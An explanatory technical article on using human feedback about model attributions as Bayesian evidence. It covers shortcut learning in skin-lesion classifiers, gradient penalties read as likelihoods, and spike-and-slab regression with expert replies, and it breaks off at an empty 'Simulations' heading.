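# Human feedback on model explanations as Bayesian evidence

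## What attributions, feedback and Bayesian updating are

In explanation-based feedback, a person looks at which parts of the input a trained machine-learning model relied on for a prediction and marks the parts it should have ignored. An algorithm then uses these marks to correct the model. Bayesian versions treat the marks, like the labelled training data, as evidence about the model's parameters and combine the two using Bayes' rule. Most of the founding methods date from 2017 to 2024, and skin-cancer diagnosis is one of their recurring test cases.

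### A classifier that relies on the wrong evidence

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues trained VGG16, a widely used image-recognition network, on photographs from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). They retrieved 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. Coloured patches (charts for calibrating colour) appear beside the lesion in 46 per cent of the benign photographs and in none of the malignant ones. The network learned this association, and when Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions, its sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it detects) fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

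The network depended only partly on the patches. After the team painted them out of benign photographs, the predicted probability of cancer rose for nearly all the photographs, but only 21.1 per cent were reclassified as "malignant", so the network was also using something in the lesion itself. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports a similar dependence on patches in a later experiment with another network. Models trained on data with patches in half the benign images reacted strongly to inserted patches, while models trained without patches ignored them.

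The patch is a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. There, a doctor may well photograph a mole next to a colour chart before anyone knows the diagnosis.

Labels alone cannot reveal the mistake, because no label in the archive contradicts it. A network that relies on the lesion and a network that relies on the patch both correctly classify a benign photograph with a patch. Only a photograph of a malignant lesion beside a patch would distinguish them, and the archive contains none. Collecting more photographs of the same kind or testing on held-out images from the archive would not reveal the mistake either, because those images have the same association between patches and benign lesions.

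Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, isolated the problem with a small image dataset in which two rules fitted every label, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Their network learned the corner rule on every random restart. For a second dataset, Decoy MNIST, they added a grey square to pictures of handwritten digits. The square's shade encoded the correct digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test, compared with 96 per cent on a test without the squares. Test data in which a spurious feature no longer goes with the label are called a shifted test set, and someone has to suspect the feature before they can build one.

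### Attributions

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The simplest kind is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, evaluated at the example being explained. A large value means a small change in that input would change the output a lot.

Take an invented model with three inputs: the irregularity of the lesion's outline (x₁), its darkness (x₂) and the area of any coloured patch (x₃). Let the probability of malignancy be

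p = σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The derivative of p with respect to each input is p(1 − p) times that input's weight. For a suspicious lesion next to a patch, with all three inputs equal to 1, the sum in the brackets is −1 and p is 0.27, so the model calls the lesion benign. The attributions are 0.39 for outline, 0.20 for darkness and −0.79 for the patch. Ignoring signs, the patch accounts for more than half of the total. Its minus sign means that a larger patch pushes the prediction towards "benign".

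Without the patch (x₃ = 0), p rises to 0.95 and the three attributions shrink to 0.09, 0.05 and −0.18. Their proportions are unchanged, but every gradient is smaller because the curve is flatter here. Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can become too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes.

Other methods compute the scores differently. Grad-CAM, made for image networks, weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by the gradients of the output and enlarges the result into a coarse heatmap. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used such heatmaps to show that a skin-lesion network attended to the patches. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, covers one part of the image at a time with a grey box and records how far the predicted probability moves. Removing the patch in the three-input model moves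 p by 0.68, whereas extending the gradient in a straight line gives a change of 0.79. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) perturbs the example many times, fits a small linear model to the outputs and uses that model's coefficients as the attribution. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, an overview of the field, explains that gradient methods need a differentiable model and continuous inputs. Sampling methods such as LIME need neither, but they need more computation and their explanations vary somewhat at random.

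The choice of attribution method matters because a person can react only to what the attribution displays. In one test, Ross and colleagues combined 30 measurements of breast tumours with 4 irrelevant measurements of iris flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut the network's accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, so the network was using them. Input gradients revealed this, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data.

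### The cycle of explanation and correction

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a cycle they named explanatory interactive learning. The algorithm selects an example, the model predicts its label, and an attribution method produces an explanation. A person checks the label and the explanation and gives feedback. The algorithm adds the feedback to the training data, refits the model and selects the next example.

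If the prediction and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in ordinary interactive labelling. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person lists the irrelevant features that the explanation presented as relevant. In ordinary labelling, the person would have no way to report the patch, because the label is already correct. The cycle doesn't specify how the reply should change the model, but Teso and Kersting's own algorithm, CAIPI, converts the list into extra training examples.

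In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) describe the same loop as a debugging session, in which people review a batch of explanations, followed by an update step. In two experiments, they asked 713 participants to confirm or move a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face in a blurred photograph. The corrections were good overall. But the classifier was fictitious and finding a face takes no training, so the result applies only loosely to a dermatologist marking up a lesion.

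Most of the methods record the reply as a feedback mask, in which a person marks the features of one example that the model should ignore. *Correcting Classification* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2021) writes the mask as a matrix with the height and width of the image, with a 1 for each irrelevant pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. In the three-input model, the mask for the photograph with the patch would be (0, 0, 1).

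A zero in the mask is weak information, because it can mean either that the person considered the feature relevant or that nobody looked at it. Ross and colleagues marked only irrelevant features because these have a clear target, a gradient of zero. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the example lies far from the decision boundary.

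Masks can be drawn by hand or generated by a program. Rieger and colleagues generated theirs by splitting each skin photograph into segments and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from typical skin. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks but had to enlarge them because some did not cover the whole patch.

Related work uses other names. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) calls training on annotations of relevant and irrelevant parts of the input "machine learning from explanations", and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses the term "explanation-guided learning". In both, the annotator may never have seen an explanation from the model. The interactive version requires the annotator to see one, and *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) still defines the approach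 by human feedback on explanations. Bekkemoen and Langseth argue on practical grounds for waiting until the model's explanations are available, because it is hard to list everything a network should ignore before knowing what it will learn.

### Bayes' rule with labels and with a reply

A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the model's parameters, θ, instead of a single set of values. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution before labels and feedback are in. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed evidence D if the parameters were θ. The posterior is the distribution afterwards:

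p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior sum to one.

Suppose that only two settings of the parameters are possible. The lesion setting relies on the mole and the patch setting relies on the patch, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. If both settings give every correct label in a hundred labelled photographs a probability of 0.95, the likelihood is 0.95¹⁰⁰ under either one, so it cancels and each posterior stays at 0.5. This is why the labels in the ISIC archive fail to distinguish the two settings. A single photograph of a malignant lesion beside a patch would have raised the posterior of the lesion setting to 0.95, because the lesion setting gives its label a probability of 0.95 and the patch setting gives it 0.05.

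Suppose a dermatologist now sees the attribution and replies that the patch is irrelevant. Using this reply requires a feedback model, which assigns a probability to each possible reply given the true parameters. Assume the dermatologist gives this reply with probability 0.9 if the lesion setting is true and, by mistake, with probability 0.2 if the patch setting is true. Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the lesion setting and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the patch setting. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives posterior probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. This one reply favors the lesion setting, which a hundred labels could not do, but how strongly depends on the two assumed probabilities. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, the posterior probability of the lesion setting would rise only from 0.5 to 0.55.

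### One best setting, or the whole posterior

Many methods look only for the peak of the posterior instead of keeping the whole distribution. The peak is the single most probable setting of the parameters, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The denominator p(D) is the same for every θ, so these methods can ignore it and maximise log p(D | θ) + log p(θ).

Using only the most probable setting can make predictions overconfident. Suppose the next patient has a malignant lesion beside a patch. The lesion setting, which is the most probable, predicts malignancy with probability 0.95. Averaging over both settings in the posterior gives 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.79. This probability is lower because the other setting still has probability 0.18 after the dermatologist's reply.

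With two settings the average is trivial. A neural network has millions of continuous weights, and the integral behind p(D) is out of reach. Sampling methods, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo, approach the exact posterior if they run long enough, but Bekkemoen and Langseth point out that they scale worse than the alternative, variational inference, which has no such guarantee. Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions, commonly an independent bell curve for each weight, and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. It does so by maximising

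E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)).

The first term measures fit to the evidence as the average log-likelihood when the parameters are drawn from q. The second measures how far q is from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The objective equals log p(D) minus the KL divergence of q from the true posterior. Because log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the objective brings q closer to the posterior, and this does not require computing the posterior.

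The two-setting example is small enough to check by hand. The figures below use only the dermatologist's reply as evidence, because the labels add the same constant to every row.

| Probability that q gives to lesion / patch setting | Fit to the evidence | Distance from the prior | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 (the prior) | −0.86 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 (certainty) | −0.11 | 0.69 | −0.80 |
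| 0.82 / 0.18 (the posterior) | −0.38 | 0.22 | −0.60 |

Certainty fits the reply best, but its penalty for departing from the prior is too large. The true posterior scores highest, and its score of about −0.60 is the logarithm of 0.55, the denominator from before. In a real network, the simple family rarely contains the true posterior. Bell curves are a poor match for a posterior with two separate peaks, one for each rule. The search then tends to settle on one peak and drop the other, which loses some of the uncertainty.

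### Two senses in which an explanation can be good

In this literature, "better explanations" can mean explanations that satisfy people or explanations that reflect how the model actually works. Jacovi and Goldberg separated the two meanings in 2020, according to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026).

Dembinsky and colleagues call the first property plausibility. It is usually measured by agreement with human masks, which is the share of attribution that falls outside the features people marked as irrelevant. For the photograph with the patch, the three-input model scores 43 per cent, because attributions of 0.39 and 0.20 fall on the lesion, out of a total of 1.38.

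Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses, whether or not people find it sensible. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three existing tests of it. "Infidelity" changes the input and measures the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attribution and the actual change (0.79 against 0.68 when the patch is removed). "Sufficiency" keeps only the features with the highest attribution and checks whether the prediction stays largely the same. "Comprehensiveness" removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes sharply. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so calling an explanation faithful means little without saying which test was used.

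An attribution can be faithful to the model but agree poorly with human feedback, or the reverse. The three-input model relies on the patch, so the attribution that puts most of its weight there is broadly faithful but agrees poorly with the dermatologist's mask. An attribution with all its weight on the lesion would agree perfectly with the mask but misdescribe the model.

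## Treating feedback as evidence rather than as a penalty

The cycle that Teso and Kersting proposed does not specify how a reply should change the model. Ross and colleagues had already offered one method in 2017, adding a term to the training loss that grows when the model is sensitive to a masked feature. They presented this term as a penalty, but minimising their loss is equivalent to finding the MAP estimate under a particular feedback model. Writing out that feedback model lets us judge whether it is plausible.

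### The penalty on masked gradients

The loss has three terms:

L(θ) = − Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A g)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

The first term measures how well the model fits the labels. ŷ is the probability the model gives a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the sum is small when the correct labels get high probabilities. The second term sums over every feature of every example. A is the feedback mask, and g is the derivative, with respect to the feature, of the log probabilities summed over all classes. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term. The third term shrinks the weights towards zero, as in most neural-network training.

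The gradient g differs slightly from the attributions in the three-input skin model. With two classes, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the patch area is w₃(1 − 2p), where w₃ = −4 is the patch's weight. For the suspicious lesion beside a patch, p is 0.27 and g is −1.85. With λ₁ = 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues used in most experiments, the penalty for this one photograph is about 3,400, while the label loss is 1.3 if the lesion is malignant.

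They chose log probabilities because these worked best in practice. The gradient also stays large when the model is confident. For the same lesion without a patch, the derivative of p shrank to −0.18, but g has a magnitude of 3.6. One weakness is that, with two classes, g is zero wherever p is 0.5, so a photograph with that prediction adds no penalty even if the model relies on the patch.

In the original experiments, the penalty did what Ross and colleagues wanted. When they masked the corner pixels in their small image dataset, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. On Decoy MNIST, masking the grey squares brought accuracy on the shifted test set up to that of a network trained on ordinary digits. When the network was trained with the flower measurements masked, removing them from the tumour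 data made almost no difference to its accuracy. In all three cases the researchers knew the spurious feature and could mask it perfectly, so the experiments tested the loss, not people's ability to give feedback. Later results are less encouraging. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues tested penalties of this kind on pictures of clothing with several kinds of planted spurious features. Agreement with the masks rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the shifted test sets rose by at most 1.6.

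λ₁ is hard to choose because the usual method, trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, fails if those data contain the same spurious feature as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label term and the gradient term have similar magnitudes. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model to random guessing. Dembinsky and colleagues instead picked the value with the best accuracy on a shifted test set. Neither procedure accounts for how reliable the masks are, although Ross and colleagues kept the penalty soft because human masks can be imprecise.

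### Reading the penalty as a noisy observation

Minimising L is the same as maximising exp(−L), which turns the sum of three terms into a product of three factors. The label term becomes the probability of the labels given the parameters. Each masked gradient contributes a factor exp(−λ₁g²), and each weight contributes exp(−λ₂θ²).

If a true value g is observed with Gaussian noise of variance s², the probability density of observing zero is proportional to exp(−g²/(2s²)). This matches the factor for a masked gradient if s² = 1/(2λ₁). The parameters that minimize the loss are therefore the most probable ones, given the labels and "observations" of zero for every masked gradient, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1/(2λ₁). By the same conversion, the weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ₂).

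Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier (2020), in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference*, credit the link between penalties and priors to MacKay's work of 1992. How a penalty's weight relates to the prior's variance depends on the label term. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) derives a weight of 1/(2 × variance) when the label term is a log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy. If the label term is a plain squared error and the labels have noise variance σ², a penalty weight of λ corresponds to a prior variance of σ²/λ.

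With λ₁ = 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.022. The patch gradient of −1.85 is about 83 standard deviations from zero, so this nominally soft penalty amounts to near-certainty that the dermatologist is right. Ross and colleagues chose λ₁ to balance two terms in a loss and did not claim such certainty.

The trained model's gradient was −1.85, and the dermatologist replied that the patch should not matter, so nobody observed a gradient of zero. The Bayesian reading supposes that there is a true setting of the parameters, which relies on the right features, and that the dermatologist knows its gradients imperfectly. Features that nobody marked then count as missing observations, which suits the ambiguity of a zero in the mask.

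The observation is also local, because it concerns the slope at one training example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They used a regression with two inputs and a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions with a length scale that sets how quickly a function can vary. At every training point, they added the observation that the derivative with respect to the second input is zero. They proved that the fitted function could still change when the second input moved, and that keeping this change small required a prior that favours very smooth functions. The proof covers only Gaussian processes, but a small neural network behaved the same way in their test. Its decision boundary was insensitive to the irrelevant input at the training points but curved elsewhere, until a strong weight penalty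 straightened it.

A model can satisfy the gradient penalty perfectly and still change its output when someone adds a patch. For example, if x is 0 when the patch is absent and 1 when it is present, the model could contain the function x − sin(2πx)/(2π). The function's slope is zero at both points, but its value rises by 1 between them.

### Is the feedback factor a prior or a likelihood?

Writing w for the model's weights, the full posterior is

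p(w | labels, feedback) ∝ p(w) p(labels | w) p(feedback | w).

The product assumes that labels and feedback are independent once w is known. If the feedback strength is fixed, the posterior is the same whether we call the last factor a likelihood or multiply it into p(w) and call the result a prior, since the posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next.

Much of the literature uses the word "prior". In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) define an attribution prior as a penalty on a model's attributions that stands for the logarithm of a prior distribution over those attributions. They call the loss of Ross and colleagues the first example. Their own penalties encode general expectations, such as that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions or that interacting genes should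 matter to a similar degree. The word "prior" fits these penalties well, since a biologist could state the expectation about genes before anyone trained a model. But a distribution over attributions is not a distribution over weights, and Erion and colleagues did not set the penalty's strength, λ, according to how strongly they believed the expectation. For their image models, they looked for the λ that made the attributions smoothest while keeping test accuracy within 10 per cent of the unpenalised model.

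The name fits the penalty in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) less well. Their "prior loss" is the squared distance between a word's attribution and a target value. They compute attributions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. In a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, they set the target to zero for words that name social groups. The predicted toxicity of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and overall accuracy was 95.8 per cent, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 95.5 per cent.

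Liu and Avci chose λ = 10⁶ by searching for the best score on labelled development data, so the strength of this "prior" depended on labels. Read as a Gaussian, the penalty gives the attribution of each listed word a standard deviation of about 0.0007 around zero. In a second experiment, with few training comments, they gave known toxic words a target of 1 and used λ = 10⁵, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.002. This makes little sense as a belief, because integrated gradients for one comment add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the neutral input, which is at most 1. Two toxic words in the same comment could both reach the target only if other words had large negative attributions. The penalty may still be useful for training, and they report that it helped when data were scarce.

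*Where Not to Learn* (2026) still calls its attribution penalty "human prior alignment", although it treats the mask as weak and possibly incomplete guidance. Bekkemoen and Langseth instead add the statement that the masked gradients are zero to the evidence in Bayes' rule, which makes it part of the likelihood. They want the probability of a zero gradient under the network's own random weights, but the gradient's distribution under those weights is unknown. The Gaussian reading of the penalty avoids this problem by assuming a noise distribution.

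"Likelihood" better describes replies to an explanation. The reply arrives after training and concerns particular examples, and the person could have answered differently, so we can ask how probable the same reply would have been if the patch were relevant. Treating replies as a likelihood also makes explicit how they accumulate. A thousand masks over the same patch count as a thousand independent observations, even if the dermatologist made one judgement and applied it to all of them.

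The choice between a likelihood and a prior also matters mathematically when the feedback strength λ can vary. A likelihood has to integrate to one over the possible observations, and for a Gaussian the normalizing constant is 1/√(2πs²). A prior has to integrate to one over the weights. For a neural network, that constant requires an integral over millions of dimensions, which changes with λ and which nobody can compute exactly.

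### Learning the feedback strength

With an explicit likelihood, the same assumptions give a full posterior instead of a MAP estimate. In variational inference, the penalty λw² on a masked weight becomes its average under the approximating distribution q, which is λ(μ² + v) if the weight has mean μ and variance v. Feedback then reduces v as well as shrinking μ toward zero, which a penalty on μ alone would not do. Wolinski and colleagues derived the condition for a penalty on q to correspond to a prior and found it restrictive, so a variational objective with an arbitrary penalty is not necessarily Bayesian.

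The explicit likelihood also allows an algorithm to estimate the noise variance. With its normalising constant included, each masked gradient adds

g²/(2s²) + log s

to the loss. Without the logarithm, the algorithm could remove the penalty by making s enormous. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) used this form to balance several prediction tasks in one network, learning each task's noise along with the weights. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, explains that the logarithm stops the noise estimates from growing indefinitely, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still teaches the method as a way to set loss weights. These works balance prediction tasks or physical equations. It is tempting to set λ₁ for human feedback in the same way.

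The logarithm prevents s from becoming too large, but it also lowers the loss as s shrinks. Suppose there are M masked gradients whose average square is m. The best noise variance is s² = m, and the feedback terms then add up to (M/2)(1 + log m), which has no lower limit. Each time the gradients and the noise both shrink by a factor of ten, the loss falls by 2.3 per masked gradient. Ignoring the feature usually worsens the label fit by only a finite amount, so the minimum lies at zero gradient and zero noise, however badly the model then fits the labels and even if the mask was wrong.

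In ordinary regression, scatter in the labels usually keeps the errors away from zero, although a network flexible enough to fit every label exactly has the same problem. The problem is inherent with masks, because every "observation" is exactly zero and the network can match it by dropping the feature.

One way out is to change the logarithm. *Transfer learning based physics-informed neural networks for solving inverse problems* (2022) uses log(1 + α²), where α is the noise parameter. The stated purpose was to keep α from growing too large, but the term also stays finite as α goes to zero. The result is no longer the logarithm of a normalised Gaussian density, however. The Bayesian remedy is to give the noise variance a prior of its own. A common choice, the inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a and b, adds b/s² + (a + 1) log s² to the loss. The best noise variance becomes

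s² = (2b + Σg²) / (M + 2a + 2),

which stays above zero for any finite number of masks.

This prevents the collapse but does not make the estimate meaningful. With a = 2 and b = 0.1, the noise variance has a prior mean of 0.1. If the model has reduced every masked gradient to zero, the estimate is 0.029 with one mask and 0.0019 with a hundred. The method treats the feedback as increasingly reliable only because the model fits it. The estimate does not measure how often the dermatologist is right. Measuring that would require other evidence, such as masks from several people who sometimes disagree or labelled examples that could contradict a mask.

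Bekkemoen and Langseth state that their method needs no hyperparameter for the feedback penalty. They set the penalty's scale from the uncertainty in the network's activations, which does not measure how reliable the annotator is.

### Two features that the labels cannot tell apart

A regression with two weights can be solved exactly. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, and suppose x₁ = x₂ in every training example. The labels then depend only on the slope w₁ + w₂. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the best fit to the labels is also exactly 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The information in the labels, which is the sum of x² divided by the noise variance, starts at 10.

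The gradient of y with respect to x₂ is w₂ everywhere, so the problem of local observations does not arise. A person who says that x₂ is irrelevant supplies the observation "w₂ is zero". Its precision, which is one over its noise variance, measures the feedback strength and equals 2λ in the penalty version when the label term is a log-likelihood. With label information T and feedback precision τ, the posterior means solve two linear equations:

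(1 + T)w₁ + Tw₂ = T  
Tw₁ + (1 + T + τ)w₂ = T.

| Label information | Feedback precision | Mean of w₁ | Mean of w₂ | Variance of w₁ + w₂ | Variance of w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.095 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.840 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.901 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 2.000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.916 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.334 |

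Without feedback, the posterior mean divides the slope equally between the two weights. The labels reduce the variance of the weights' sum from its prior value of 2 to 0.095, but the variance of their difference stays at 2. Even a hundred times more label information would make only the sum almost certain and leave the variance of the difference unchanged. The MAP estimate is 0.476 for both weights, which doesn't show that the data constrain only their sum.

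One piece of feedback with precision 10 moves most of the slope to w₁, and more labels of the same kind do not move it back. The labels determine the sum of w₁ and w₂, but the prior and the feedback determine how that sum is divided. When the label information T rises from 10 to 1,000, the mean of w₂ rises only from 0.076 to 0.083, because the total slope moves closer to 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = (1 + τ)w₂, which does not contain T, so at a feedback precision τ of 10 the ratio of the two means is 11 to 1 for any number of labels.

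The same example shows that averaging over the weights does not solve the problem of learning the feedback strength. Given the labels alone, w₂ has mean 0.476 and variance 0.524. The probability density of observing zero then comes from a Gaussian with mean 0.476 and variance 0.524 + s². This density stays finite when s is zero, but it is also highest there, because zero is within one standard deviation of the mean that the labels give. The best estimate of s from this one reply is therefore zero, which would mean that the person never makes mistakes.

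Feedback therefore matters most where the labels don't determine the parameters, even if the feedback is wrong. If the person had wrongly said that x₁ was irrelevant, the two means would have swapped, and the model would have fit the training labels equally well.

Labels on a different kind of example can correct such a mistake. Suppose the true weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so that the feedback "w₂ is zero" is wrong, and add examples in which x₁ is zero and only x₂ varies. If these examples carry label information of 10, equal to the precision of the feedback, the posterior means of w₁ and w₂ are 0.456 and 0.498. With information of 100, the labels largely outweigh the feedback, and the means are 0.089 and 0.902.

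## Feedback on which variables matter in a sparse regression

When a person calls a variable irrelevant, they usually mean that it does not belong in the model. The regression with two identical inputs could not represent this, because under its Gaussian prior feedback could pull a weight towards zero but never make it exactly zero. *Knowledge elicitation via sequential probabilistic inference for high-dimensional prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) uses a regression in which each variable has a probability of belonging in the model, and a person's reply changes that probability directly. The method is intended for problems with few examples and many variables, such as genomics, where one more example may mean one more patient.

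Their expert judges a variable in general instead of marking it in one example. This difference matters little in a linear model, because the gradient with respect to a variable equals its coefficient at every example. The expert also answers questions about variables without needing to see an explanation of any prediction, which is a bigger departure from Teso and Kersting's cycle. The model's current state determines only which question comes next.

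### A prior that allows coefficients of exactly zero

The prediction is a weighted sum of m variables, with coefficients w₁ to w_m and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Sparse regression assumes that most of the coefficients are zero. The spike-and-slab prior expresses this in two steps for each variable j:

γⱼ = 1 with probability ρ, and 0 otherwise;  
wⱼ ~ Normal(0, ψ²) if γⱼ = 1, and wⱼ = 0 if γⱼ = 0.

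The inclusion indicator γⱼ records whether variable j is in the model. The "slab" is the broad bell curve for the coefficients of included variables. The "spike" puts all its probability on exactly zero, whereas even a very narrow bell curve would give that single value no probability. The prior inclusion probability ρ sets how sparse we expect the model to be. With 100 variables and ρ = 0.1, we expect ten to matter before seeing the labels. Conditioning on the labels then gives each variable its own inclusion probability.

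### Two kinds of reply

Daee and colleagues give a feedback model for each of two kinds of knowledge. In the first, the expert reports the value of a coefficient, and the report is the true value plus Gaussian noise:

f ~ Normal(wⱼ, ω²).

In the second case, the expert says only "relevant" or "irrelevant", and the reply matches the true γⱼ with probability π. The feedback strength is ω² in the first case and π in the second.

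Suppose a variable has an inclusion probability of 0.7 given the labels, and the expert calls it irrelevant. With π = 0.95, an expert would say this about an included variable with probability 0.05 and about an excluded one with probability 0.95. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, so the inclusion probability falls to 0.035/0.320, or 0.11. With π = 0.7, both products are 0.21, and the probability falls only to 0.5. A reply of "relevant" multiplies the odds of inclusion by π/(1 − π), and a reply of "irrelevant" divides them by it. This factor is 19 for π = 0.95, 2.3 for π = 0.7, and 1 for π = 0.5, where the reply has no effect.

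A reply about one variable also affects others through the labels. Take the two identical inputs again, with label information of 10, a best-fitting total slope of 1, a slab variance of 1 and ρ = 0.5. Given the labels, at least one input almost certainly belongs in the model, and each has an inclusion probability of 0.65. If an expert with π = 0.95 calls the second input irrelevant, its probability drops to 0.09 and that of the first rises to 0.92, even though the expert was not asked about the first.

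A reported value carries much more information. Suppose ψ is 1 and ω is 0.1, as in the simulations of Daee and colleagues, and the expert reports a coefficient of 0.5. If the variable were excluded, the report would be off by five standard deviations, so the odds of inclusion rise by a factor of more than 20,000 before any labels are seen. The report also gives the coefficient's sign and approximate size, which an answer of "relevant" does not.

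However, few people can give such a report. *PriorWeaver* (2025), which describes a tool for turning analysts' knowledge into priors, points out that analysts know observable quantities such as age and income better than regression coefficients. A coefficient is the effect of one variable with all the others held fixed, so its value depends on which other variables are in the model. In their experiments on real data, Daee and colleagues considered only replies about whether a variable was relevant, which they thought more realistic.

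Daee and colleagues model the replies with a likelihood rather than multiplying them into the prior, because the likelihood also predicts replies not yet given. Their method of choosing questions requires those predictions.

### Choosing the next question

With hundreds of variables, an expert cannot comment on them all. The algorithm therefore looks for the variable whose reply should change the model's predictions most. For each variable that nobody has been asked about, it does the following:

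1. It predicts the reply. If the current inclusion probability is r, the expert will say "relevant" with probability πr + (1 − π)(1 − r).
2. For each possible reply, it computes the posterior that would result and the new predictions for all the training inputs.
3. It measures the KL divergence of the new predictive distribution from the old one at each training input and adds these up.
4. It averages the totals for the two replies, weighted by the probabilities from the first step.

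The result is the expected information gain, and the algorithm requests feedback on the variable with the highest gain. After receiving the real reply, it updates the posterior and rescores the remaining variables.

For example, suppose there is a single training input with xⱼ = 1, the noise variance is 1, and the coefficient would be exactly 1 if the variable belonged in the model. With an inclusion probability of 0.7 and π = 0.95, the expert will say "relevant" with probability 0.68. That reply would move the predicted mean from 0.70 to 0.98, a divergence of 0.04, while "irrelevant" would move it to 0.11, a divergence of 0.15. The score is the average of these divergences weighted by the probability of each reply, or about 0.07. A variable with the same coefficient and an inclusion probability of 0.98 scores only 0.003, because the reply is unlikely to change the prediction much. If the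 inclusion probability is 0.7 but the coefficient would be 0.1, the score is below 0.001, because the prediction hardly depends on the reply.

The rule assumes that the expert will answer and that the answer depends only on the truth, so it would give too much weight to a reply from someone who repeats the model's estimate.

### Making the calculation fast enough

An exact posterior would have to cover all 2^m combinations of included and excluded variables, where m is the number of variables. Daee and colleagues approximate it mainly with expectation propagation. This method replaces each difficult factor of the posterior, such as one variable's spike-and-slab prior, with a simpler one, then refines the replacements one at a time. For each, the algorithm divides the replacement out of the current approximation and multiplies in the exact factor. It computes the mean and variance of the result,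 then chooses a new replacement that gives the approximation the same mean and variance. It repeats these steps for all the factors until the replacements stop changing.

Expectation propagation matches means and variances, which minimises the KL divergence of the target from the approximation. Variational inference minimises the divergence in the other direction. For a coefficient that is either zero or close to 1, expectation propagation therefore gives a wide bell curve that covers both values instead of a narrow one around either. Choosing questions depends on a good estimate of this uncertainty. Daee and colleagues still use a variational update for the labels and the noise variance.

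Running the whole procedure for every possible reply would be too slow, because with 824 variables and two replies each, choosing a single question would require 1,648 posteriors. The preprint by Daee and colleagues describes a shortcut in detail. For each candidate variable, the algorithm adds the hypothetical reply, updates the reply's factor and that variable's spike-and-slab factor once, and leaves the other factors unchanged. These updates are calculations with single numbers and change the precision of only one coefficient, so a standard matrix identity gives the new covariance of all the coefficients without another full matrix inversion. The resulting scores are approximate, so the experiments also test whether they are good enough to rank the questions.

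### Simulations

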